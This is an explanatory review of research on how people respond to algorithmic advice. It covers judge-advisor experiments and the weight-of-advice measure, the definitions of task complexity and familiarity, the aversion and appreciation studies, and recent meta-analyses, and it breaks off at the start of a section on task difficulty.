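# How task complexity and task familiarity affect people's use of algorithmic advice

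## How are responses to algorithmic advice measured, and what counts as a complex or familiar task?

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation or estimate that a person understands to come from a computer program and can accept, adjust or ignore. Examples include a diagnosis suggested to a doctor and an arrival time predicted for a traveller. Psychologists have run experiments on advice between people since the 1990s and have extended them to advice from programs. People ignore some good algorithmic advice and follow some bad advice. Two possible reasons are the complexity of the task and the person's familiarity with it. Complexity, familiarity and people's responses to advice are all harder to define and measure than they seem.

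Suppose someone estimates that Berlin is 200 kilometres from Prague. A program then gives 300, and she changes her answer to 240. The straight-line distance is about 280 kilometres, so the advice helped her, and moving further towards it would have helped her more. Researchers want to measure how far she moved, preferably with a number they can compare across people, questions and advisors.

### The judge-advisor experiment

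Researchers usually get that number from a judge-advisor experiment, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design in 1995. The participant is called the "judge" because they make the decision, and the "advisor" is whoever or whatever supplies the advice.

In a session, the participant reads a question and enters a first estimate without help. The screen then shows the advisor's estimate, on the same scale, usually with a few words about where it comes from. The participant then enters a final estimate, which can be the first one, the advisor's or any other value. This repeats over a series of questions, and some experimenters pay for accuracy. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, the questions usually concern quantities such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical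 event or the distance between two cities. Quantities are convenient because a participant can move part of the way towards the advisor's estimate.

To study responses to algorithms in particular, experimenters often give participants the same estimate but tell some that it came from a model and others that it came from a human expert. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) includes this comparison. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" when people give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice, and "algorithm appreciation" when people give advice more weight because it is labeled as coming from an algorithm.

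The first estimate is needed to measure the effect of advice, because a final answer close to the advice could come from someone who changed her mind or from someone who thought so all along. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no independent first answer, because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. They add that people who have committed themselves to a guess may stay anchored to it. If so, judge-advisor experiments probably understate how far people would follow the same advice in ordinary use. The alternative is to show the task and advice together, but few researchers do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a first answer, while only 4 showed the advice at the outset (some did both).

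### Weight of advice

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the Berlin question, this gives (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 40 / 100 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she moved halfway from her first estimate to the advice.

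*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much weight people typically give advice, pooling 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants in total. It groups advisors by how the experimenter described them to participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice from those whose description suggested poor advice (such as a novice), 37% for those described neutrally (such as another participant much like oneself), and 48% for those whose description suggested good advice (such as an expert, or the average of many earlier answers).

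These figures illustrate egocentric discounting, the tendency to weigh one's own estimate more heavily than someone else's. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so a weight of about 0.5 on advice is a sensible default when neither party is known to be better. The best weight depends on who knows more, and on the Berlin question it was 0.8. People fall short of the default with a neutral advisor and barely reach it with one the experimenter has presented as good. They also weigh a neutral stranger's advice almost the same as a novice's, with a difference of only five percentage points.

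Only the description of the advisor independently predicted the overall weight. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of participants' age, gender or national culture. The average weight in individual datasets still ranged from 0.40 in an experiment on holiday and furniture costs to 0.68 in one on coffee sales.

The meta-analysis is useful to research on algorithms mainly as a baseline. A weight of 0.4 on a program's advice does not by itself show aversion, since people give slightly less weight to advice from an ordinary person. But Bailey and colleagues counted programs among the possible advisors without comparing them with people, and their main literature search dates from February 2020. The averages therefore describe advice in general, before conversational AI systems came into wide use.

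### Where the weight misleads

The formula gives no weight when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Estimates that almost equal the advice are a bigger problem in practice, because the formula then gives a weight that can be absurd. Suppose the person had first guessed 298 kilometres, seen the advice of 300 and settled on 305. Her weight would be 7 / 2 = 3.5. Had she settled on 290, it would be −4. She may only have reconsidered the question and rounded differently, but one such weight can affect an average more than a dozen ordinary ones.

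*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a typical method to keep extreme ratios from distorting the average. For one summary of the results, the analysis drops every round in which the advice is less than five units from the first estimate. It then sets any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, and averages first within each participant and then across participants. This makes a person who moves away from the advice look the same as a person who ignores it, which removes some of the evidence needed to test whether people recoil from algorithms.

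The main analysis in the same paper avoids the problem by another route. It looks for the single weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that best fits all rounds at once, by minimising the sum of the squared errors

(final estimate − first estimate − *w* × gap)²

where the gap is the advice minus the first estimate. Leaving the limits on *w* aside, the solution is the average of the individual weights, with each one counted in proportion to the square of its gap. Two rounds are enough to see the difference. In one the gap is 100 and the person moves 40, for a weight of 0.4; in the other the gap is 2 and she moves 7, for a weight of 3.5. The plain average is 1.95, which is meaningless. The pooled weight is (100 × 40 + 2 × 7) / (100² + 2²), or about 0.40. The price is that rounds with distant advice now decide nearly everything.

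The weight people give to advice depends on how far it is from their first estimate. In earlier work, Yaniv sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that the weight fell as the distance grew. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) treated distance as a continuous quantity in six experiments. It found that the weight was low for advice very close to the first estimate, higher in the middle range, and low again for advice far away. With near advice, people often kept their answer, presumably because the difference seemed too small to act on. With far advice, they moved further in absolute terms, but by a smaller share of the gap. For example, someone who moves 60 kilometres towards advice 300 kilometres away gives it a weight of 0.2, while someone who moves 40 kilometres towards advice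 100 kilometres away gives it a weight of 0.4.

Schultze and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. Advice close to people's own estimates raised their confidence even when they did not change those estimates. An advice weight of 0 can therefore mean that a person dismissed the advice or took it as confirmation.

People's first guesses vary widely on hard questions, so even excellent advice tends to be further from them than on easy questions. This difference in distance may raise or lower the average weight people give to advice, even if their opinion of the advisor stays the same. A comparison of easy and hard questions that does not report or control for the distance cannot rule out this explanation.

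The average weight can hide how individuals responded. The mean is 0.5 if a hundred people all move halfway towards the advice, but also if fifty adopt it fully and fifty ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several data sets and found that the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and in between. Himmelstein's model has two stages. A person first makes a quick choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise go on to the more laborious task of deciding how far to move. In 2026, researchers fitted a model of this type to more than 100,000 answers from 49 judge-advisor experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied greatly between experiments and between people, and in some experiments people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

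A rise in mean weight from 0.3 to 0.4 on a harder task could have several explanations. Everyone may have relied slightly more on the advisor, or a tenth of the participants may have given up on the question and copied the advisor's number, which would be much more worrying if the advice were wrong. Researchers can tell these apart only if they report how many participants declined the advice, adopted it or compromised.

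### Yes-or-no choices

In many decisions, people can't move partway toward the advice, as when a bank must either grant or refuse a loan. For these decisions, Raees and Papangelis describe two measures. The agreement fraction is how often the final decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction is how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice.

Agreement with advice is a poor measure of people's response to it on its own, since much of that agreement would have occurred without the advice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports a pre-study with ten students, none of whom changed an answer that the advice had confirmed. In the main experiment, participants therefore saw advice only when it contradicted them, and they knew this. This saved time, but it also meant that participants could tell the program's answer differed from theirs as soon as advice appeared,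 and that they never saw the program confirm their answers.

Neither count reflects whether the advice was right. The weight of advice doesn't either, which is probably its most serious limitation for anyone who cares about the quality of decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

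| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct following |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct overriding |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting right advice in favour of a worse judgement of one's own, and overreliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Schemmer and colleagues turn the table into two rates:

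relative AI reliance = correct following / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = correct overriding / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A person who always knew when to follow the program's advice would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always followed it would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never followed it would score the reverse.

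They tried out the rates in an online experiment, with 199 people in the final analysis. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's verdict. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the program was right on half of them. Among participants who saw only the verdict, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the program also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to about 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed much the same at 69%.

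People kept their right answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, so they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. They switched to right advice only 30% of the time. Such similar rates are what one would expect of people who mostly stick to their first answer and cannot tell good advice from bad, so it seems generous of Schemmer and colleagues to take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, people switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time, so they may have had some ability to tell the two apart. The two rates should therefore be read together.

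The same overall rate of following advice can also lead to very different accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues work through a case of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the program is right on seven. Suppose a person follows seven recommendations and overrides three. If she overrides the three wrong recommendations, she gets all ten decisions right. If she overrides three right ones, she gets four right. Overriding a mix of right and wrong recommendations gives six or eight. If she cannot tell right from wrong recommendations and chooses at random which seven to follow, her expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which is lower than the 70% she would get by following the program every time.

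Final accuracy alone doesn't show how well people use advice either, because it can rise when people get better at telling right advice from wrong or when they merely follow a good program more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from a program that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. The program was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed, but showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Detecting this effect required measuring separately how often people followed right advice and wrong advice.

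Researchers disagree about whether overreliance includes cases in which the person's initial answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments used a definition that includes these cases, because the person ended up with wrong advice. Another 10 used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes them because the advice did not mislead anyone. As a task gets harder, people and programs are likely to be wrong together more often, so overreliance under the first definition can rise even if no one abandons a right answer.

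### What makes a task complex

Task complexity is a property of the task, determined by how many elements it has, how they depend on one another and whether they change. This definition goes back to Wood (1986), who distinguished three sources of complexity. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use his account in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* to decide how people and AI should share a piece of work. Component complexity is the number and variety of steps and the number of separate information sources a person has to process. Coordinative complexity comes from the relations between the parts. Dynamic complexity arises when the world changes during the task.

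On a delivery round, a driver with forty parcels faces more components than a driver with four. The round requires coordination if the order of the stops matters, for example because the frozen goods have to go first and one customer is home only until noon. It involves change if roads close and customers cancel during the round, so that the driver has to keep revising the plan. A round can have a lot of one kind of complexity and little of the others.

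By this account, the classic judge-advisor questions are hardly complex. The distance from Berlin to Prague is a single quantity that does not change, and estimating it requires no coordination. Such questions differ mostly in difficulty, meaning how likely a given person is to get them wrong. Difficulty depends on the person as well as the task. The Berlin question is trivial for a pilot who flies the route but hard for someone who has never looked at a map of central Europe. An experiment that compares easy distances with hard ones therefore varies difficulty but not complexity. The hotel reviews also show that a task can be difficult without being complex. Each review is a short text, yet people's unaided answers were right only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

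Irons and colleagues describe uncertainty as a felt inability to predict accurately, which can come from missing information or from a poor grasp of the problem. More information or study can remove some of this uncertainty, but the rest is irreducible, even when a task is simple and familiar. For example, an experienced judge with a short file still can't be sure whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Even the best possible program will get some of these cases wrong, so a single error is weak evidence that a program is bad.

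A subjective task has no single right answer. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a music recommendation, whose quality depends on the listener. Researchers can still compute a weight of advice for subjective ratings, but overreliance and underreliance are undefined when no answer counts as wrong.

Published comparisons do not always separate uncertainty from subjectivity. When the advisor was described neutrally, Bailey and colleagues found that people took more advice on estimates that were "subjective and uncertain" than on objective ones. That category includes forecasts of coffee sales, which can later be checked against actual sales, and ratings of physicians, which are largely a matter of opinion. The finding therefore cannot show whether people take more advice because the outcome is not yet known or because they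 regard other people's opinions as part of the answer.

A last concept related to complexity is verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check whether a piece of advice is correct. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is laborious, but a person can check a program's proposed factors with one multiplication. In many other tasks, verification cost rises with complexity. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that people find it harder to detect and correct an AI system's errors as complexity increases. Mishra and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies of explanations, write that whether a person can verify a claim independently predicts reliance better than the presence of an explanation does.

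Lai and colleagues add that tasks of all these kinds also differ in where the right answer comes from. In some tasks people set the standard, as when they label photographs of horses, and a program can at best match them. In others the answer depends on outside events, such as whether a borrower repays, and a program may find patterns that people miss. A study that compares "simple" photo labelling with "complex" credit decisions therefore changes the source of the right answer as well as the complexity, which affects how much better than the participant the program is likely to be. Lai and colleagues warn that people may rely on AI more to begin with when they find a task harder, so the results may not apply to tasks at which people outperform the program.

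Task complexity is also easily confused with the complexity of the advisor. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* compares a transparent model that uses few features with an opaque one that uses many. The comparison varies the algorithm, but the participant's task of estimating a property's value can be the same in both conditions.

### What makes a task familiar

"Familiarity" is also ambiguous, because people can be familiar with a task, with algorithms in general, or with a particular algorithm. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a program that predicts share prices. An investor may know how to read company accounts and what tends to move a share price. This is task familiarity, which is knowledge of a task or its domain gained through experience. A software engineer may know nothing about shares but understand how prediction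 programs work and where they tend to fail, which is familiarity with algorithms in general. A client who has followed one program's forecasts for a year is familiar with that algorithm's record, and may know little about either markets or software.

There is no reason to expect these kinds of familiarity to have the same effect. An investor who knows the market has her own opinion to compare with the program's. Familiarity with algorithms may change what she expects of them, but it doesn't give her an opinion about the market. Knowing the program's record should make her rely on it more if the record is good and less if it is bad. In their experiment, Mahmud and colleagues limited this last kind to familiarity with *superior* performance, so any effect would reflect the good record as much as familiarity with the program. A finding that "familiar users rely more on algorithms" is therefore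 of little use unless we know what the users were familiar with.

Task familiarity is also hard to separate from complexity. For an estate agent who has priced a thousand flats, a new flat has as many features as it has for anyone else, such as floor area, storey, street and the state of the kitchen. But she probably recognises a type of flat she has sold before and adjusts for one or two oddities, rather than working through the features one at a time. The task is still as complex in Wood's sense, but it feels less complex to her. The evidence that familiarity reduces felt complexity is indirect. Mahmud and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced people were more confident in their own abilities, and Raees and Papangelis note that the overload a complex task produces depends on the person's perception and capabilities. If familiarity does have this effect, then asking participants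 "how complex was this task?" measures a blend of the task and the person's history with it.

A study's design can also confound complexity with familiarity. Suppose an experimenter asks people to estimate rents in their own city from three facts about each flat, and the yields of corporate bonds from twelve facts about each company. If participants give the program's advice more weight for the bonds, the experimenter cannot tell whether this is because there were more facts or because they knew less about bonds. A better design would use only rents, vary the number of facts, and recruit both locals and newcomers. If the extra facts raised the weight equally in both groups, complexity would be the likelier cause. If locals gave the advice less weight than newcomers did, whichever number of facts they saw, that would point to familiarity, provided the two groups did not differ in other relevant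 ways. The experimenter would also need to report how wrong the first estimates were and how far the advice was from them, because differences in either could also affect the weight.

Raees and Papangelis found that studies of appropriate reliance seldom relate their measures to the difficulty of the task or the skill of the participants. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In samples like these, a complex task will usually be unfamiliar too.

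## Do people on the whole avoid algorithmic advice or favour it?

On average, people respond slightly less favourably to algorithms than to humans, but results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Much depends on whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes and whose judgement it is compared with. The two papers that introduced the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" differ on both points, so their findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest.

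### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each of a number of real past applicants, such as test scores and the quality of the application essay, and predicted how well each student later did, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. The model was more accurate but was still off by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants.

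The first study had 361 participants in four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, each followed by the true result. Another group made its own 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten new applicants. They made one choice for all ten before starting, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

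*An example data analysis*, a later reanalysis of the original data, reports that 64% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it (116 of 181), compared with 24% of those who had (44 of 180). Seeing their own errors made almost no difference to people's choices. Participants would have earned $1.78 on average with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own. Across all five studies in the original paper, 83% of people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, so an unlucky sample does not explain why so many rejected it.

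Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The confidence ratings in the first study fit this conclusion. On a five-point scale, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1, while those who had seen it perform rated theirs at about 2.6. People's confidence in their own forecasts barely differed between the two groups.

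Another of their measures is less clear-cut. In a study with a different task, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's forecasts lowered their estimate for the model to about 15, and people who had made forecasts lowered their estimate for themselves to about 8. Both estimates fell by roughly half, so participants may partly have learned that the task was much harder than it looked.

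The size of the effect also varied. In the two airline studies, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, the model made about half as much error as people did, and seeing it perform put participants off much less than in the admissions task. In the larger study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Most of these participants chose the model whether or not they had seen it perform, though the share was lower among those who had (55%, compared with 63%).

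### Weighing the same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor design instead. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were truthful, because the advice was an average of many earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm.

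| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph (Experiment 1A) | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the music chart (1B) | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date (1C) | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight again, with one other participant as the human advisor (2) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

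The algorithm label raised the weight by between 0.12 and 0.16 in every row. The result for the third task is the most surprising, since romantic attraction seems hard to calculate. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict that result. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to favour the human advice, by 0.14.

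People can show appreciation in this sense and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues gave more detail about the sources, explaining that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. A sensible weight is about 0.5 for one stranger's advice and close to 1 for the average of 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but fell further short of the sensible weight for the algorithm.

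The human advisors in these experiments were also ordinary participants, alone or in a crowd. An algorithm can easily seem better than a stranger guessing someone's weight from a photograph, so we cannot infer from these results whether people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor or a financial adviser.

### Why the two results are compatible

Logg and colleagues based their third experiment on the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*. The 403 participants in the experiment chose which estimate would determine their bonus, with no information about past performance. Some chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and others chose between the algorithm's and another participant's. Their choices can be compared with those in the first admissions study.

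| Experiment | Performance seen beforehand | Human alternative | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | None | Own forecasts | 65% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Own | Own forecasts | 63% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Model's | Own forecasts | 26% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Both | Own forecasts | 23% |
| Logg and colleagues, Experiment 3 | None | Own estimate | 66% |
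| Logg and colleagues, Experiment 3 | None | Another participant's estimate | 88% |

In both papers, about two thirds of people chose the algorithm over their own judgement when they had not seen either perform. The close match is partly coincidence, because the tasks differed. On the airline task, inexperienced participants in the earlier paper were roughly indifferent between the model and themselves. Still, neither paper found that people reject algorithms from the start. Logg and colleagues complain, with some justification, that other researchers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general distrust that its control groups did not show.

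Seeing errors is the largest difference in the table. People also gave up the algorithm more readily for their own judgement than for a stranger's, which looks like egocentric discounting again. Participants in the third experiment rated their confidence in the algorithm at about 3.8 out of 5, in themselves at 2.9 and in another participant at 2.5. An experiment that pits an algorithm against the participant's own judgement therefore measures people's opinion of themselves as well as of algorithms.

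But self-regard cannot fully explain the aversion. In their last study, Dietvorst and colleagues gave 354 people a choice between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. Again, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although participants overall chose it more often than those in the first study had.

The results could also depend on how a study measures the use of advice. Suppose someone's first estimate is 100, the algorithm's is 200, and she settles on 140. Her weight of advice is 0.4, which is more than people typically give a neutral human advisor. If the experimenter had made her choose between 100 and 200, she would probably have kept her own 100, because it is closer to 140. She would then seem to reject the algorithm's advice, even though she seemed fairly receptive to it under the first design.

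People can still favour algorithms when they have to choose between sources of advice. In the second experiment by Logg and colleagues, one group had to choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant before seeing either, and 39 of 52 people (75%) chose the algorithm. The choice format probably matters most when one option is the person's own answer.

The two papers suggest that laypeople start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and become less willing once they see how often it is wrong. In a fourth experiment by Logg and colleagues, however, national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people.

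### Objective and subjective tasks

People's trust in algorithms may also depend on the kind of task. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants in total. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests more on opinion or intuition. People were less willing to trust algorithms with subjective tasks, apparently because they thought machines were capable of logic but not of intuition or feeling.

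Most of the participants were people who saw advertisements online. In one of the experiments, which Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) also describes, four Facebook advertisements offered either dating or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one. A click is real behaviour outside the laboratory, which is rare in this literature, but it shows only curiosity about a service, because viewers had not yet received any advice.

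The dating result seems to contradict Logg and colleagues' third task, in which people preferred an algorithm's predictions about attraction, but the situations were quite different. Those participants predicted a stranger's ratings on a numerical scale, and the human advice came from a crowd of 48 people with no special knowledge. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for dating advice is thinking about their own life, and may well imagine the human adviser as an expert.

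Castelo and colleagues also found that people's view of a task can change. In another experiment, participants used an algorithm's advice to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 among those who read about indicators and 0.22 among those who read about feelings. The gap almost disappeared (0.40 versus 0.36) when participants had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. The task was the same throughout, so the difference must come from what people believed about the task and about algorithms.

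They also report that people rely more on algorithms for tasks they have experience with. Their examples are film recommendations on Netflix and directions on a phone, which suggests that they mean experience with the algorithms rather than with films or roads.

### What the averages show

In 2025, three teams published meta-analyses that pool hundreds of comparisons between how people respond to AI and how they respond to humans. The meta-analyses cover much more than advice, including robots, chatbots and systems that make decisions on their own.

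To combine results measured on different scales, researchers convert each one into a standardised difference, *d*. This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ within the groups. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, the weights of 0.45 and 0.30 differ by 0.15, and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so *d* was about 0.42. In the meta-analyses, a positive *d* means that people responded better to the AI than to the human, and a negative *d* means the opposite.

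Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found that people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans on average (*d* = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

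The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14, but results vary widely between experiments. In the statistical output published by Zehnle and colleagues, the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study of this kind would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. The next experiment could therefore plausibly find a strong preference for humans or a strong preference for AI. About 96% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part.

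Some of the differences that Zehnle and colleagues found help explain the results of the two founding papers. The average effect was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01, or no preference either way, when it was not. Four fifths of the effect sizes involved an expert, so the overall figure mostly reflects comparisons that Logg and colleagues never made. Preferring an expert is also not necessarily aversion in the strict sense, since people may reasonably think the expert is better. The average was −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human and −0.11, not significantly different from zero, where it performed better.

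How much control the person keeps also seems to matter. The average effect size was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, the latter again indistinguishable from zero. A program that only gives advice is presumably closer to AI with limited autonomy, which accounted for only a fifth of the effect sizes. The overall average may therefore overstate people's reluctance to take algorithmic advice.

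In their meta-analysis, Zehnle and colleagues found little support for a general divide between objective and subjective tasks. The averages were −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Objectivity therefore looks like a weak predictor of whether people will accept an algorithm in a new setting. This doesn't refute Castelo and colleagues, because they varied how people saw a single task, while the meta-analysis sorted very different experiments into two broad groups.

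Aversion has also shrunk over time. The average was −0.42 for studies published between 2015 and 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the more recent studies, the average was about zero for judgements of competence and performance, but −0.19 for what people did or said they would do, a slight preference for humans. The newest studies date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to today's conversational systems. It is also hard to tell how much of the decline came from changes in attitudes and how much from changes in what researchers studied.

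Zehnle and colleagues argue that aversion partly results from artificial research methods, and that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Their own comparisons support this only modestly. The average effect was somewhat closer to zero when participants had money at stake and when researchers measured actual behaviour, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the few field studies showed slightly more aversion than the rest. The scarcity of realistic studies is more worrying. Only 12% of the effect sizes came from studies with real incentives and 15% from studies that measured behaviour, while 90% came from studies that presented the AI to participants in text alone.

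Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal tailoring. They analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and coders rated each study's setting on both conditions. The average *d* was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 where at least one failed. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of a task that meets both conditions. Skin cancer diagnosis does not, because people want a diagnosis to take account of them as individuals even if the AI is at least as accurate as a doctor.

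This describes the literature better than a single average does, although part of it is almost self-evident. The coders rated how capable people think AI is in a given setting, and we would expect people to prefer whatever they think is more capable. It is more informative that perceived capability was not enough to make people prefer AI. In settings where AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal treatment, the average was −0.43 when eight outlying results were left out.

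Results varied widely even within the favourable group. Its average was 0.27 with or without the outliers, and without them the 80% prediction interval ran from −0.14 to 0.67. A designer who met both conditions could reasonably hope that people would prefer AI, but could not count on it.

The supplement to the paper by Qin and colleagues includes another test relevant to the idea that people trust machines with logic. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning each setting involved. In settings that involved much logical reasoning and little need for personal tailoring, the average was −0.20, so people still leaned towards humans. They seem to care more about whether the AI is good at the particular task than whether the task is logical.

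Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with more than 119,000 people, and also found a small and declining reluctance to accept AI. They expected people to be more willing to accept systems that advise than systems that carry out the task themselves, and found that the system's role made a significant difference.

The meta-analyses draw on the same literature and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also conflict on some details. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, with an average effect of −0.83 from only 13 effect sizes, while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for intangible algorithms.

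### Complexity and familiarity in the meta-analyses

None of the three meta-analyses estimates the effect of task complexity or task familiarity. Qin and colleagues tested features of the AI, the study, the sample, the publication and the country, such as the country's unemployment rate and internet use. Zehnle and colleagues coded tasks for objectivity and the seriousness of their consequences, and samples for age, gender and region. Li and colleagues looked at whether the task's setting was professional or private, and at moral relevance, privacy and the risk of harm to society. They also looked at participants' age, gender and region, and whether they were students.

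Some of these variables are related to task familiarity or complexity. People in a professional setting may know the domain, and a task that needs logical reasoning may have many interdependent parts. But neither variable is a reliable substitute, because many studies set in workplaces recruit the general public, and a short logic puzzle can be demanding without having many elements. Li and colleagues suggest that people will favour a specialised AI over a general one as tasks become more complex, but they offer this as a reason for comparing the two kinds of AI and did not code complexity itself.

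The two founding papers contain a little evidence on difficulty. In the second study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 206 people forecast the success of business school applicants after seeing both the model's forecasts and their own. Some were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within 5 percentiles, and others according to their average error. The 20-percentile group was less likely to choose the model, although the difference from the 5-percentile group was borderline significant. People in the 20-percentile group were also more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 out of 5 against 2.7), but about as confident in the model as the others were. Every group saw the same kind of applicants and information, so an easier target was enough to make people more likely to favour their own forecasts.

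In their first experiment, Logg and colleagues asked participants how difficult it had been to judge the weight of the person in the photograph. The answers were unrelated to how much participants relied on the advice, however it was labelled. But everyone judged the same photograph, so this result only compares people who found the same task harder or easier. It doesn't show how changing the task would affect their use of advice.

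## Do people rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder?

People tend to give advice more weight when a question is harder. In the clearest experiments on this, they did so whether the advice came from other people or from an algorithm, and the increase was only slightly larger for the algorithm. Those experiments used a single task, counting people in photographs. Studies of other tasks have produced weaker results, and at least one seems to have found the opposite.

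### An older finding about human advice

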